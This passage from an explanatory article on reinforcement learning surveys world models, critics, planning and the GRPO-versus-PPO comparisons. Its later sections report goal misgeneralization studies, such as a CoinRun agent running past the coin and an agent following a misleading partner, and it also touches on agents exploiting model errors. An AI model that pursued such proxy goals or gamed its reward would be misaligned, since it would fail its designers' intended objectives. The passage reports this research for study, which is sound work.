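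The model was trained on data from earlier actors, so its error under the current one is unknown. A stricter version of the bound assumes that this error can grow by 2ε_π. Each extra model step then adds more error than it removes, so the bound is tightest when the model isn't used at all. Janner and colleagues acknowledge this and base their case for short rollouts on measurements instead, which showed that models trained on more data lose less accuracy as the actor changes.

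On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO did as well after 300,000 steps as SAC did after 3 million. Model-free SAC learned only slightly faster with as many updates per step as MBPO, so most of the gain came from the imagined data. On the hopper, single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. The model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but these gave worse results than shorter ones, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to learn from.

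Another test for exploitation directly compared a trained policy's returns in the model with its real returns. The two matched closely on the hopper, and the model tended to predict returns that were too low on the other tasks. An exploited model would have predicted returns that were too high, so short rollouts seem to have prevented exploitation on these tasks. But they don't remove false values, because even a one-step rollout ends in an imagined state that the critic has to evaluate.

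### Ensembles and penalties for uncertainty

MBPO also trains several models on different samples of the data and picks one at random for each imagined step, so an action has to look good in most of the models before the actor learns to prefer it. Suppose four of five models predict an average payout of 4 at R and the fifth predicts 8. An agent that had only the fifth model would value the right turn at 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. Choosing among the five at random gives an average value of 0.9 × 4.8 = 4.32, so the robot correctly goes left.

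Like STEVE's weights, this protection fails if the models share an error. The models can also become too similar. In Wong's experiment, the ensemble's models soon made nearly identical predictions, and removing the measure of their disagreement made little difference.

*MOPO* (2020) goes further and penalises uncertainty. It is for offline training, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't collect more data to correct the model. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) describes it as a single round of MBPO with a changed reward:

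r̃ = r̂ − λu(s, a)

Here r̂ is the predicted reward, u is an estimate of the model's error, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model predicts a reward of 8 at R with an uncertainty of 4, and 5 at L with an uncertainty of 0.2. With λ = 1, turning right is worth 3.6 and turning left is worth 4.32, so the robot goes left. With λ = 0.5, the values are 5.4 and 4.41, so it goes right. If the true reward at R were 8, the stronger penalty would make the robot miss the better room.

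The theory behind MOPO guarantees good performance relative to policies that stay where the model's uncertainty is low. The guarantee requires u to be at least as large as the real error, but in practice u is an estimate from the ensemble. MOPO originally used the largest standard deviation that any of the models predicted, which measures randomness as well as lack of knowledge. Because the payout at R is either 0 or 10, even a perfect model would predict a standard deviation of 4.9 there. The penalty would therefore discourage the robot from going to R however much data it had.

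*Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) remarks that MOPO often fails to match expert performance even when the recorded data includes it. An overly strong penalty could be the cause, but the remark does not establish this.

Plan2Explore, by contrast, rewards disagreement between models. An agent that can still collect data benefits from visiting uncertain places, but one limited to recorded data is safer avoiding them. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies MOPO's penalty to a world model for real robots and trains the actor with PPO.

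Dreamer 4 also trains its actor in a fixed model, but it penalises departures from the human players' behaviour rather than penalising uncertainty. Training in the model improved its results in the real game, so much of what the actor learned was useful outside the model, although the actor may still have exploited some of the model's errors.

### Where imagined data made agents worse

MBPO's original results came from OpenAI Gym, a set of simulated control tasks. In *Stealing That Free Lunch*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024) tested MBPO on six Gym tasks and 15 from the DeepMind Control Suite, which uses the same physics engine. They kept MBPO's settings the same and used one-step rollouts. MBPO learned faster than SAC on Gym, but on six of the Control Suite tasks it never improved on a random policy, while SAC did. ALM, another agent that trains on imagined data, showed the same pattern.

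The paper's conclusion overstates the harm by describing it on all 15 tasks, since its detailed results show that MBPO learned as fast as SAC on some of them. The paper also notes that DreamerV3 learns very efficiently on the Control Suite, so these failures don't extend to every agent that learns from imagined rollouts.

On the six tasks where MBPO failed, the model's predictions were poor even over one-step rollouts, where errors could not accumulate. Its error stayed above 25% of the size of the correct prediction, and above 100% for the hopper, whereas on Gym it fell well below 25%. On a task where a humanoid has to stand up, even a small share of imagined data greatly reduced the return. Replacing the model with the simulator let MBPO learn where it had failed before, but on four of the six tasks in this test it still did not consistently learn faster than SAC.

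Most of these failures don't look like exploitation. On several of the tasks, the critic's values were far too low or close to zero. Values that low can lead to the deadlock that Schmidhuber described. With some four-legged robots, the critic's overestimation did increase. Periodically resetting the actor and critic helped MBPO on those tasks, but SAC with the same resets did better.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil at first considered the gap fundamental. Their follow-up, *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025), traced much of it to two details of how the model learns. The first is that one network predicts both the next state and the reward, whose magnitudes can differ greatly. With a squared-error loss, an error of 1 in a position counts four times as much as predicting 0 for a reward of 0.5. On the humanoid task, the model predicted rewards near zero, and because it generated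 95% of the critic's training data, the critic's values fell too.

The second detail is that the model predicted the change in the state instead of the next state. This often works well when states change slowly, but on the humanoid task it made the predictions much more uncertain. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil rescaled the states and rewards separately and had the model predict the next state directly. Neither change was enough alone, but with both, MBPO outperformed SAC on five of the seven tasks classed as failures in the follow-up (six in the first paper) and kept its performance on Gym.

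The follow-up also tested two agents that use uncertainty to limit the effect of bad predictions. M2AC filters out uncertain imagined steps and penalises their rewards. MACURA, from *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024), adapts its rollouts to where the model seems reliable. Both failed on the humanoid task until the researchers made the same two changes to their models. This was only one task, but the result makes sense, because removing or penalising rewards that look too high can't restore rewards that the model has wrongly reduced to zero.

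The two remaining failures were both hopper tasks. Removing the hopper's contact sensor, whose signal changes abruptly when the foot touches the ground, let the repaired MBPO match SAC at standing but not at hopping. The model predicts each next state as a single bell curve, which fits abrupt changes poorly. Ha and Schmidhuber similarly used a mixture of several curves to handle either-or events, such as whether a monster shoots.

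## What happens when one part is left out

Researchers have built capable agents that lack either an actor, a critic or a world model. Comparing them with complete agents helps show what each part contributes, although few of these comparisons change only one thing.

### Without the actor

A robot with no actor has to work out its next move from the model every time it reaches the fork. This is easy with two turns and a two-step plan. But ten two-way choices give 1,024 possible plans, and 20 give more than a million, so most planners try a sample of plans and refine the best ones.

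PETS, the agent in Lambert and colleagues' study of objective mismatch, works this way. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, gave it five networks that each predict a probability distribution over the next state. The spread of a single network's predictions represents randomness in the environment, while disagreement between the networks represents a lack of data. The designers supply the reward function. At each step, PETS does the following:

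1. The planner samples a few hundred sequences of actions.
2. For each sequence, it makes 20 copies of the current state and moves each copy forward using one of the five networks.
3. It scores the sequence by the average total reward of the 20 copies.
4. It samples new sequences close to the best ones, and repeats this several times.
5. The robot carries out only the first action, then plans again.

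On four simulated tasks, PETS reached the final performance of the model-free agent PPO in fewer than 100 trials. On the half-cheetah, it needed 8 times fewer samples than SAC and 125 times fewer than PPO. A version with a single network and no estimate of uncertainty did worst. Chua and colleagues also tried to train an actor by passing gradients through the networks, but this did not work well. They suspected chaotic gradients, which also affect other long chains of derivatives.

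PlaNet, the predecessor of Dreamer, plans from images. For each decision, it runs ten rounds of search with 1,000 candidate plans per round, each 12 steps long, for a total of 120,000 imagined steps (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018, *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*). It then repeats the chosen action for two to eight frames and starts the next search from scratch, because reusing the old plan could keep it near a poor solution. The table compares PlaNet with D4PG, a model-free agent, and with the same planner using the simulator as a perfect model.

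| Task | PlaNet (1,000 episodes) | D4PG (100,000 episodes) | Planner with perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 821 | 862 | 850 |
| Reacher | 832 | 967 | 964 |
| Cheetah | 662 | 524 | 656 |
| Finger | 700 | 985 | 825 |
| Cup | 930 | 980 | 993 |
| Walker | 951 | 968 | 994 |
| Average | 816 | 881 | 880 |

PlaNet, which plans with a learned world model and has no actor or critic, came close to the scores of D4PG, a model-free actor-critic method, with a hundredth of the episodes. On the finger task, the planner still scored 160 points below D4PG when it was given a perfect model, so part of the gap must come from the search or the short plans. Dreamer, which uses a world model with an actor and a critic, later averaged more than twice PlaNet's score on a larger set of tasks.

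PlaNet and PETS also lack a critic, so it is hard to attribute their weaknesses to the missing actor. If the robot at the fork plans only one step ahead, both turns earn 0 and it has no reason to prefer either. A critic would supply the values of L and R. Hafner and colleagues suggested adding a value function to PlaNet to account for rewards beyond the end of the plan.

*Q-Guided Stein Variational Model Predictive Control via RL-informed Policy Prior* (2025) provides a cleaner test, using an agent with all three parts. The actor proposes a few action sequences, and the planner refines them using the model and the critic. When the researchers replaced the actor's proposals with random ones, the agent failed to learn a simple reaching task, even though they gave the planner more sequences and more rounds of refinement. The result covers only one task, but it agrees with Hamrick and colleagues'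 finding that MuZero's search does badly when it doesn't use the actor.

### The computing cost of planning

The same researchers timed several agents on one laptop graphics processor. SAC's actor took 0.3 milliseconds to choose an action, TD-MPC took 14.7 and PETS took 578. Chua and colleagues note that a robot usually needs a decision within 50 milliseconds, so PETS was more than ten times too slow on this hardware.

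Much of the difference between PETS and TD-MPC comes from the amount of search. PETS tried 350 plans of 15 steps in each of five rounds, while TD-MPC tried 100 plans of five steps in each of three rounds. TD-MPC can use shorter plans because its critic estimates the value of the state at the end of each plan.

*Residual Policy Learning* (2018) calls PETS "intractably slow" for its purposes and instead uses a table of the actions PETS chose in 500 states. In a new state, the agent copies the action from the closest stored state. The table is a crude actor, since it maps states to actions without any search. The agent in *Theoretically Guaranteed Policy Improvement Distilled from Model-Based Planning* (2023) instead trains a network on the results of planning. It learned faster than PETS and reached higher final performance.

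An actor can't always make up for the absence of the planner. *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2022) reports that, once trained, the original TD-MPC performed as well with half as many rounds of planning, but generally did worse when the actor chose actions alone. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports that the full TD-MPC2 agent averaged 657 on its DeepMind Control tasks, while the actor alone averaged 367.

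Planning can also be an occasional correction. In *Back on Track* (2026), a robot normally follows a large trained policy, and a planner steps in only when a monitor triggers it. When triggered, the planner uses a small world model of 30 million parameters and adds 27 milliseconds to the 45 that the policy takes for each control step.

### Without the critic: GRPO

The best-known recent case of removing the critic comes from training language models. When a language model answers a question, the state is the question plus the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word). The next state is the old text with the new token at the end, so there is nothing for a world model to learn. The reward often comes only when the answer is complete, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

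PPO trains a critic to estimate, after every token, what the final reward will be. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), gives two reasons for dropping the critic. It is typically about as large as the language model, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train it to be accurate at every token when only the last one earns a reward. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO keeps two copies of the model in memory, while PPO keeps three.

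GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model writes four answers, and only the first is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Training makes the first answer more likely and the others less likely. If three answers had been correct, each would have had an advantage of 0.58, and the wrong one −1.73.

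The average of 0.25 replaces the critic's V(s) at the start of the answer. But GRPO has no estimate for any later point, so every token in an answer receives the same advantage. If the correct answer contains a mistake that the model fixed two lines later, training reinforces the mistake as much as the fix. An accurate critic would give a lower value after the mistake and a higher one after the fix.

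GRPO also learns nothing from a group whose answers are all right or all wrong. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that every advantage is then 0, and the only remaining gradient comes from the term that keeps the model close to its starting version. Without a critic, GRPO therefore needs more samples per question. If the model gets a question right 5% of the time, a group of four answers is all wrong 81% of the time. With 64 answers, the number that *DeepSeekMath* used, this falls to 4%.

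These samples are easy to collect in language-model training because the computer can repeat the same question as often as needed. Without a critic, a robot would have to return to the fork and repeat the trip under the same conditions, whereas a critic can evaluate a single trip.

### The return of critics in language-model training

Plain PPO can fail badly on long reasoning problems. In *VAPO*, Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) used it to train a 32-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, and the model scored 5% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Its answers became very short, and it stopped reasoning before it answered.

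They traced this to the critic. It had started as a reward model that scores finished answers, so its estimates for unfinished ones were biased. PPO's usual setting of λ = 0.95 made the problem worse. A reward 100 tokens away had a weight of only 0.95¹⁰⁰, about 0.006, so the critic learned almost entirely from its own biased estimates.

VAPO therefore trains the critic on complete returns from a fixed policy before it starts to train the actor. It then uses λ = 1 for the critic's targets, which removes bootstrapping. For the actor, λ depends on the length l of the answer:

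λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 × l)

The actor's advantage estimates then reach ahead by about 5% of the answer's length, or 50 tokens in a 1,000-token answer and 500 in a 10,000-token one. With λ = 0.95, they reach about 20 tokens ahead regardless of the answer's length. Yue and colleagues also set the critic's learning rate to twice the actor's so that the critic could keep up with changes in the policy, much as in the theory of fast critics and slow actors.

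| Training method | AIME 2024 score (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 5 |
| VAPO without pretraining the critic | 11 |
| VAPO without the separate λ for the critic | 33 |
| GRPO (DeepSeek's result) | 47 |
| DAPO, an improved method without a critic | 50 |
| VAPO | 60 |

The first three rows show that a bad critic is far worse than none. VAPO's ten-point lead over DAPO is weaker evidence for the critic, because VAPO also adds a loss that trains the model to imitate correct answers, and it scored 54 without that loss. VAPO also keeps GRPO's practice of sampling several answers to each question, and scored five points lower without it. The exam has only 30 questions, so a ten-point lead is three questions, although three training runs all peaked between 60 and 61.

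An earlier version of the method, in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025), had already scored 48.8 on AIME, against 47.0 for DeepSeek's GRPO. *TPPO* (2026) reports the same pattern on a smaller model, with 3 billion parameters. The untrained model averaged 11.6% on a set of mathematics tests. Plain PPO raised this to 16.3%, GRPO to 19.0%, and TPPO, which changes how the critic learns, to 19.9%. The improved critic made up plain PPO's shortfall against GRPO, but its lead over GRPO was less than a point.

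*VIMPO* (2026) trains no separate critic network but still estimates value, which it derives from the actor's own probabilities. It scored 20.8 on AIME 2025, compared with 17.6 for GRPO.

Critics may matter more when a language model acts over many turns, such as searching a website and then filling in a form. *CAPO* (2026) argues that a single score for a whole episode can't separate the good decisions from the bad ones, while a critic can assign credit to each decision but needs extra memory. To avoid this extra memory use, *GAGPO* (2026) computes TD-style estimates for each step directly from a group of episodes, without a critic network.

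The most systematic comparison is *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026), which gave PPO and GRPO the same actor objective in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO generally did better with small batches. With larger batches, GRPO often outperformed versions of PPO that bootstrap heavily and matched those that bootstrap lightly. GRPO needed larger batches to match PPO on longer and more complex tasks. After accounting for computation, the researchers found that critics were worth using at small compute budgets, but their benefit shrank as budgets grew.

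When there are only a few answers to a question, a critic is probably more accurate than a group average because it uses what it learned from earlier questions, while the average uses only those few answers. With enough answers, the average is accurate and has none of the critic's bias. Whether an agent needs a critic therefore depends on how easily it can try again from the same state.

### Without the world model

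An agent without a world model learns only from steps in the real environment, so it should need more of them. Comparisons of PETS with SAC, MBPO with SAC, and Dreamer with D4PG all fit this expectation. But the model-free agents in those comparisons date from 2018 or earlier, and such agents have since improved a great deal.

One line of work enlarges the critic. Making the network bigger often destabilised training, but careful regularisation prevents this. Nauman and colleagues reported in 2024 that BRO ("Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic"), an agent with a large regularised critic, outperformed leading model-based agents across 40 simulated control tasks and nearly solved the dog and humanoid tasks. SimBa changes the network's architecture so that it can be enlarged without destabilising training. *EfficientTDMPC* (2026), which proposes a model-based agent, lists BRC and SimBa-v2, the successors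 of BRO and SimBa, among the strong model-free agents that a new method has to beat.

Another approach uses a world model's training signal without generating imagined rollouts or plans. MR.Q, from *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), learns its internal representation partly by predicting the next latent state and the reward, then trains an ordinary actor and critic on that representation. The paper compares it with DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and PPO across 118 environments. MR.Q was the strongest agent overall in continuous control, although it fell slightly behind TD7, another model-free agent, on the Gym tasks. On Atari, the claim is only that MR.Q beat the model-free agents PPO, DQN and Rainbow.

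*The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested MR.Q with planning added. The researchers ran agents for a million steps on more than 50 tasks from Gym, the DeepMind Control Suite and HumanoidBench, and averaged the scores within each of four groups. Planning cut MR.Q's score from 1.46 to 0.67 in one group and from 0.84 to 0.65 in another. It made almost no difference in the third and raised the score from 0.31 to 0.38 in the fourth.

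Without planning, MR.Q beat TD-MPC2 in three of the four groups, by as much as 1.46 to 0.41, and lost in the fourth by 0.48 to 0.58. TD-M(PC)², which keeps TD-MPC2's actor close to its planner, beat MR.Q narrowly in one group and clearly in another (0.44 to 0.31). Planning therefore seems to help when the rest of the agent is trained for it, but adding it to an agent that works well without it can do harm. One possible cause of this harm is the mismatch between actor and planner that Lin and colleagues measured.

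On standard simulated robots, then, agents without a world model now need about as little real experience as agents with one. But the agents still use different amounts of computation per real step, so the same number of steps can involve different amounts of training. *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control* (2026), for example, compares MR.Q, which makes one update per step, with a SimBa agent that makes two on some tasks. It also takes many of its scores from other papers.

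These results provide less evidence about tasks where rewards are rare, such as finding diamonds in Minecraft, or where the reward function changes and an agent could reuse its model.

MR.Q is called "model-free", but it learns to predict the results of its actions, as a world model does, and only leaves out the imagined rollouts. Its success suggests that part of the benefit of a world model comes from the representation the agent has to learn to make these predictions. He et al. suspected that this was also true of MuZero.

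### Planning inside a network without a world model

A network can also learn something like planning without being trained to predict anything. The main evidence comes from Sokoban, a game where the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez and colleagues used an ordinary actor-critic method to train a recurrent network called DRC on Sokoban. DRC has no world model and no search procedure, but its layers run several times before each move. When they gave the trained agent extra rounds of computation before its first move, it solved more levels. A planner would benefit from the extra computation, but so might a network that needs longer to process a complicated picture.

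Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found a related habit in their own copy of the agent, which often made pointless moves at the start of a level even though every step carried a small penalty. Extra computation before the first move reduced these pointless moves. The agent had apparently learned to move back and forth while its network continued to work on the level.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that each read one piece of information from the network's activations. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto that square, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together, the probes' outputs form a map of the route the agent is going to take, and this map became more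 accurate as the network ran for longer.

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the activations. They added the pattern for a particular direction at chosen squares to put a different route into the map, and the agent often followed it, which shows that the plan affects the agent's moves. The plans formed in a way that resembled a search working forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time.

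DRC still has an actor and a critic, and its plan is in the layers that feed both. The experiments don't show that DRC contains a general model of Sokoban that could predict the result of any move, including moves it would never consider. They also used a small network whose layers have the same grid layout as the board, which made the plans unusually easy to find.

### A theorem about general agents

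*General Agents Contain World Models* (Richens et al., 2025) proves that any agent that can reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals has learned a model of its environment, and that an outside observer can recover this model from the agent's choices.

The proof uses choices between goals. Suppose an observer lets the robot choose between two goals for its next ten visits to R, getting at most k payouts or getting more than k, and can tell from its first action which it has chosen. R pays with probability 0.4, so "at most 3" succeeds 38% of the time and "at most 4" succeeds 63% of the time. A competent robot therefore chooses "more than 3" when k is 3 and "at most 4" when k is 4. From this switch, the observer can infer that the probability is close to 0.4. More visits make the estimate more precise, and the observer can recover the whole model by repeating the procedure for other states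 and actions.

The recovered model is more accurate when the agent fails less often and can handle longer goals. The result assumes that the agent sees the full state and that the environment has a finite number of states, fixed rules, and a way to reach every state from every other. Richens and colleagues also show that an agent that optimizes only the immediate result of its actions need not contain such a model.

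The main objection to saying that the agent "contains" a world model is that the theorem shows only that its choices carry enough information to reconstruct the environment's probabilities. The theorem doesn't show that the agent has a separate predictor or imagines outcomes before it acts. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal would also satisfy it. Agents such as Dreamer and MR.Q usually learn to maximise one reward function, so an observer can't give them the many goals that the procedure needs. The Sokoban experiments give more direct evidence of what happens inside a particular agent, but the theorem covers a wider class of agents than researchers have examined internally.

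### Language-model agents in learned simulators

Oh distinguishes explicit world models, which an agent can run forward to predict future states, from implicit ones, where the predictive information is spread through a network with no separate dynamics function. Language-model agents can have either kind. The next state is trivial to predict when the agent writes an answer, but when it clicks a link or runs a command, the response comes from outside the agent, and a real website can be slow, costly and hard to reset.

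*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen et al., 2025) describes DreamGym, which replaces the real environment with a language model. Given the agent's action and the history so far, the model reasons about what should happen, then writes the next state and the reward. The agent trains on these exchanges with PPO or GRPO. This resembles Dreamer's imagined rollouts, except that the states are text and GRPO uses no critic.

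Chen and colleagues report that DreamGym beat every other method by more than 30% on WebArena, a set of website tasks where ordinary reinforcement learning is impractical. On tasks where training in the real environment is possible but expensive, agents trained only in DreamGym's simulator matched agents trained in the real environment. Starting in the simulator and finishing in the real environment improved performance further, with far fewer real interactions than usual. Training in the simulator still carries a risk of model exploitation.

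*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a single language model as both the agent and the simulator, whereas DreamGym uses separate networks. The model tries actions, learns to predict the states that follow, and then learns to imitate an expert's actions. Across eight environments, this generally worked better than only imitating the expert.

In such an agent, the policy and the world model share all their weights, so researchers can't remove one and measure what the agent loses. To find out whether the agent uses its predictions when it acts, they would need probes and interventions like those used on Sokoban agents, but on a network thousands of times larger.

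## Which part holds the agent's goal

A robot that has learned to turn left at the fork behaves as if its goal were the reward at L. But four different things could be what it is optimising:

- the reward function, which the designers or the environment fixed
- the reward predictor, which scores each imagined step
- the critic's values, which estimate everything that follows
- whatever result the actor's behaviour tends towards, regardless of the other three

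In the maze where the robot trained, all four favour the left turn, so its behaviour there doesn't show which one it is pursuing.

### Why the candidates agree in training

All three learned parts train, directly or indirectly, on the same real rewards, which pulls them towards the same behaviour. But each part learns only from situations that come up in training, and it can learn to rely on anything that always accompanies the reward there.

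Suppose the reward at L comes from a charging point. In every training maze, the charging point stands in a round room on the left, under a red lamp, and the square room on the right gives nothing. The reward predictor could learn that a red lamp pays 5, the critic that a round room is worth 5, and the actor that left is the way to turn. None of these shortcuts would raise the training loss. When the designers change the maze, however, the four candidates favour different turns:

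| Change to the maze | Reward function | Reward predictor | Critic | Actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Left | Left | Left | Left |
| The charging point moves to the square room | Right | Left | Left | Left |
| The charging point and the lamp both move | Right | Right | Left | Left |
| The robot arrives from the opposite side | Right | Right | Right | Left |

### Why the critic should not copy the reward function

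The critic's values include later rewards, so they should usually differ from the reward function's outputs, as they do at the original fork. Such a difference is not in itself a sign of a wrong goal. An empty corridor one step before the fork is worth 4.05, more than a room that gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. A critic that copied the reward function would score both turns at 0 and give the robot no reason to prefer either.

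If the critic satisfies the Bellman equation for the real rewards, the real environment and the current actor, an agent that pursues value also pursues the sum of future rewards. The two goals differ only when the critic is wrong, as it is about the round room after the charging point has moved.

### Changing one part at a time

We can find out what controls a robot by changing one part and seeing whether the robot acts differently. Two robots are at the original fork, where L gives a reward of 5 and R gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.4. One follows its actor, which almost always turns left. The other looks ahead one step, adds the predicted reward for each turn to the critic's discounted value for the next state, and takes the turn with the higher total. It also turns left, because the total is 4.5 for left and 3.6 for right. Both robots keep training on real steps and imagined rollouts.

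| Change | Actor alone, at once | One-step look-ahead, at once | After more training | What training undoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real payout at R doubles to 20 | No change | No change | Both robots learn to turn right, if they visit R often enough | Nothing, because the old estimates are now wrong |
| The reward predictor gives 2 for the right turn itself | No change | Turns right (2 + 3.6 = 5.6) | The actor learns to turn right in imagined rollouts | The false 2, once real right turns earn 0 |
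| The critic puts V(R) at 8 | No change | Turns right (0.9 × 8 = 7.2) | The actor may drift right for a while if λ is below 0.75 | The false 8, because imagined payouts still average 4 |
| The model swaps the places that the turns lead to | No change | Turns right, because the model predicts L there | The actor learns to turn right in imagined rollouts | The swap, because real turns contradict it |
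| The actor gives the right turn a probability of 0.9 | Turns right nine times in ten | No change | The actor returns to turning left | The actor's new preference, because the critic still favours L |

Changing the real reward has no immediate effect on either robot, because neither uses the reward function to choose its actions. If training has stopped, the change will never have an effect. The post *two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics* makes the general point that, after deployment, an agent with a training cut-off only selects actions, while an agent that keeps learning also keeps changing what it aims for.

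Changes in the reward predictor, the critic and the predicted dynamics immediately affect the look-ahead robot's actions, but not all of them change its goal. When the model swaps the two destinations, the robot turns right because it predicts that L is on the right. It is still trying to reach L but is mistaken about the route, so a new action is weak evidence of a new goal.

The look-ahead robot also reveals a false reward prediction sooner. It immediately turns right and collects real rewards of 0, which correct the reward predictor. The robot that follows its actor keeps turning left until imagined training has changed the actor, and the error can last until then unless the robot's memory holds enough earlier right turns.

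*Discovering Agents* (2022) formalises this test by checking whose best choices would change if one mechanism changed and everything else stayed fixed. Applied to a one-step actor-critic system, the test finds two agents with different objectives. The actor's is to pick the action with the highest critic score, and the critic's is to make its scores match the real reward. If actions start leading to different states, the critic's best scores change, but the actor's best response to any given scores stays the same. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) adds that the whole system still seems to pursue reward although neither part maximises it, and models the pair as one collective agent. Both descriptions fit the robots, because a single part determines the next action, while the loop as a whole follows the real reward if it collects the right experience.

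### When researchers changed the real reward

In practice, that loop can fail to adapt to a changed reward. In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) trained PlaNet and DreamerV2 to move a simulated arm to one of two targets. Target 1 gave a reward of 4 and target 2 gave a reward of 2. Once the agents had learned this, the researchers cut the reward at target 1 to 1 and started every episode in a zone around it that the arm could not leave. Neither agent worked out that target 2 was now the better choice from everywhere outside the zone, although this experience and its model should have been enough to do so.

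The reward predictor caused the failure. When the agents kept their old data, it continued to overestimate the reward at target 1. When the researchers cleared the memory and refilled it with 50 random episodes, the predictor learned the new reward at target 1 but forgot the rewards elsewhere. PlaNet has no actor or critic, so its failure came from planning for rewards that no longer existed, not from an outdated policy or value estimate.

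*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) had DreamerV2 and PlaNet forget old data only around the places they had just visited, and both then performed close to optimally after a local change in the environment. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) found the same failure to adapt in the regular versions of PlaNet and Dreamer. MuZero did somewhat better on a simple car task in *The LoCA Regret* (2020), adapting more effectively than a model-free agent but falling well short of what a correct model would allow.

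This is hard to predict from performance on the original task. Wan and colleagues also compared three simple agents that stored their models and values in tables. All three learned the first task about equally well, but only one adapted to the second. Another failed because it updated only the value of the state it was in, so what it learned about target 1 never changed its values for the rest of the maze. Wan and colleagues think the same problem partly explains MuZero's difficulties.

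### CoinRun

While these experiments changed the reward, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) kept the reward function the same and changed the environment, so that the reward no longer occurred in its usual surroundings. The paper studies goal misgeneralization, a failure in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than the intended reward. It defines the agent's behavioural objective as the reward function that the agent's behaviour appears to optimise.

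CoinRun is a video game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which gives the only reward, 10. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. The agent still missed the coin less often than one that couldn't see it would have, so the coin had some effect on the actor. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

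The researchers then tested the critic on 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a visible coin. The critic's values were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them at any stage.

If the actor had been following these values, the agent would have stopped at the end wall. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked just before the agent reached the wall, yet the agent walked through the wall all 114 times it reached it. They conclude that the actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall, while the reward was for reaching the coin. They call the actor's objective a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

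This is strong evidence that the actor and the critic can learn different things from the same rewards, but weaker evidence that the critic has its own goal. In training, the coin was always next to the wall, so the critic's high value there was a correct prediction, which became wrong only when the coin moved. The actor's behaviour also fits the table of interventions, because an agent that follows its actor doesn't use the critic to choose actions. An agent with the same critic and a one-step look-ahead would probably have stopped at the wall if its model predicted the next states correctly. The same trained parts could then seem to have different goals depending on which of them chose the action.

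Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in three other tasks:

| Task | Training | Test | Behaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the upper right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the upper right corner |
| Maze with a line | Reward for reaching a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys; only chests pay | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

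"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" distinguishes a wrong goal from incompetence by comparing whether an agent's path is better explained by the pursuit of some reward function or by a fixed rule without any goal. In a small grid world, a policy that walked to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, compared with 7% for one that had only memorised a route. The calculation becomes impractical in large environments, so the paper relies on the agent's visible behaviour for CoinRun.

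The agents in the video-game tasks were all trained with PPO and had no world model, so the results don't show what a reward predictor would have learned from CoinRun or how a planner would have used it.

### Later tests

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order. During training, it could follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers substituted a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following it and collected more and more negative reward. The agent received its past rewards as input, so it had the information it needed to stop.

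In another of their tasks, shields protect the agent from monsters, but only apples earn a reward. An agent trained on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone. Training on episodes of 100 steps fixed this, much as placing the coins randomly did in CoinRun. Shah and colleagues count behaviour as consistent with a goal if it performs well at that goal, whether or not the agent represents the goal internally.

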